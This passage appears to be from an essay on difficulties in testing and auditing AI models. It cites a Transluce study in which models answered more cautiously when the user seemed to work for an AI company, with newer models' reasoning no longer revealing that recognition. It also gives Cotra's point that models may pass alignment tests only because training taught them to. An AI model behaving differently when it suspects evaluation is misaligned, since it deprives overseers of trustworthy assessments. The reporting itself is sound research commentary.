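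Testing methods are a more basic difficulty. In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this. Chiodo suggests observing models covertly. Steinhardt replies that checking a random sample of conversations won't help anyone anticipate new problems.

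Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but AI developers rarely make structured claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Cotra works at METR, so she is criticising expectations of her own profession.

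A reviewer arguably doesn't always need a standard. METR showed that Anthropic's public sentence gave a different impression from its private one, and readers can see why that matters without an agreed test for dangerous acceleration. But a reviewer without a standard can only offer a judgement, and if the company redacts the evidence behind it, other researchers can't use that evidence to develop a standard.
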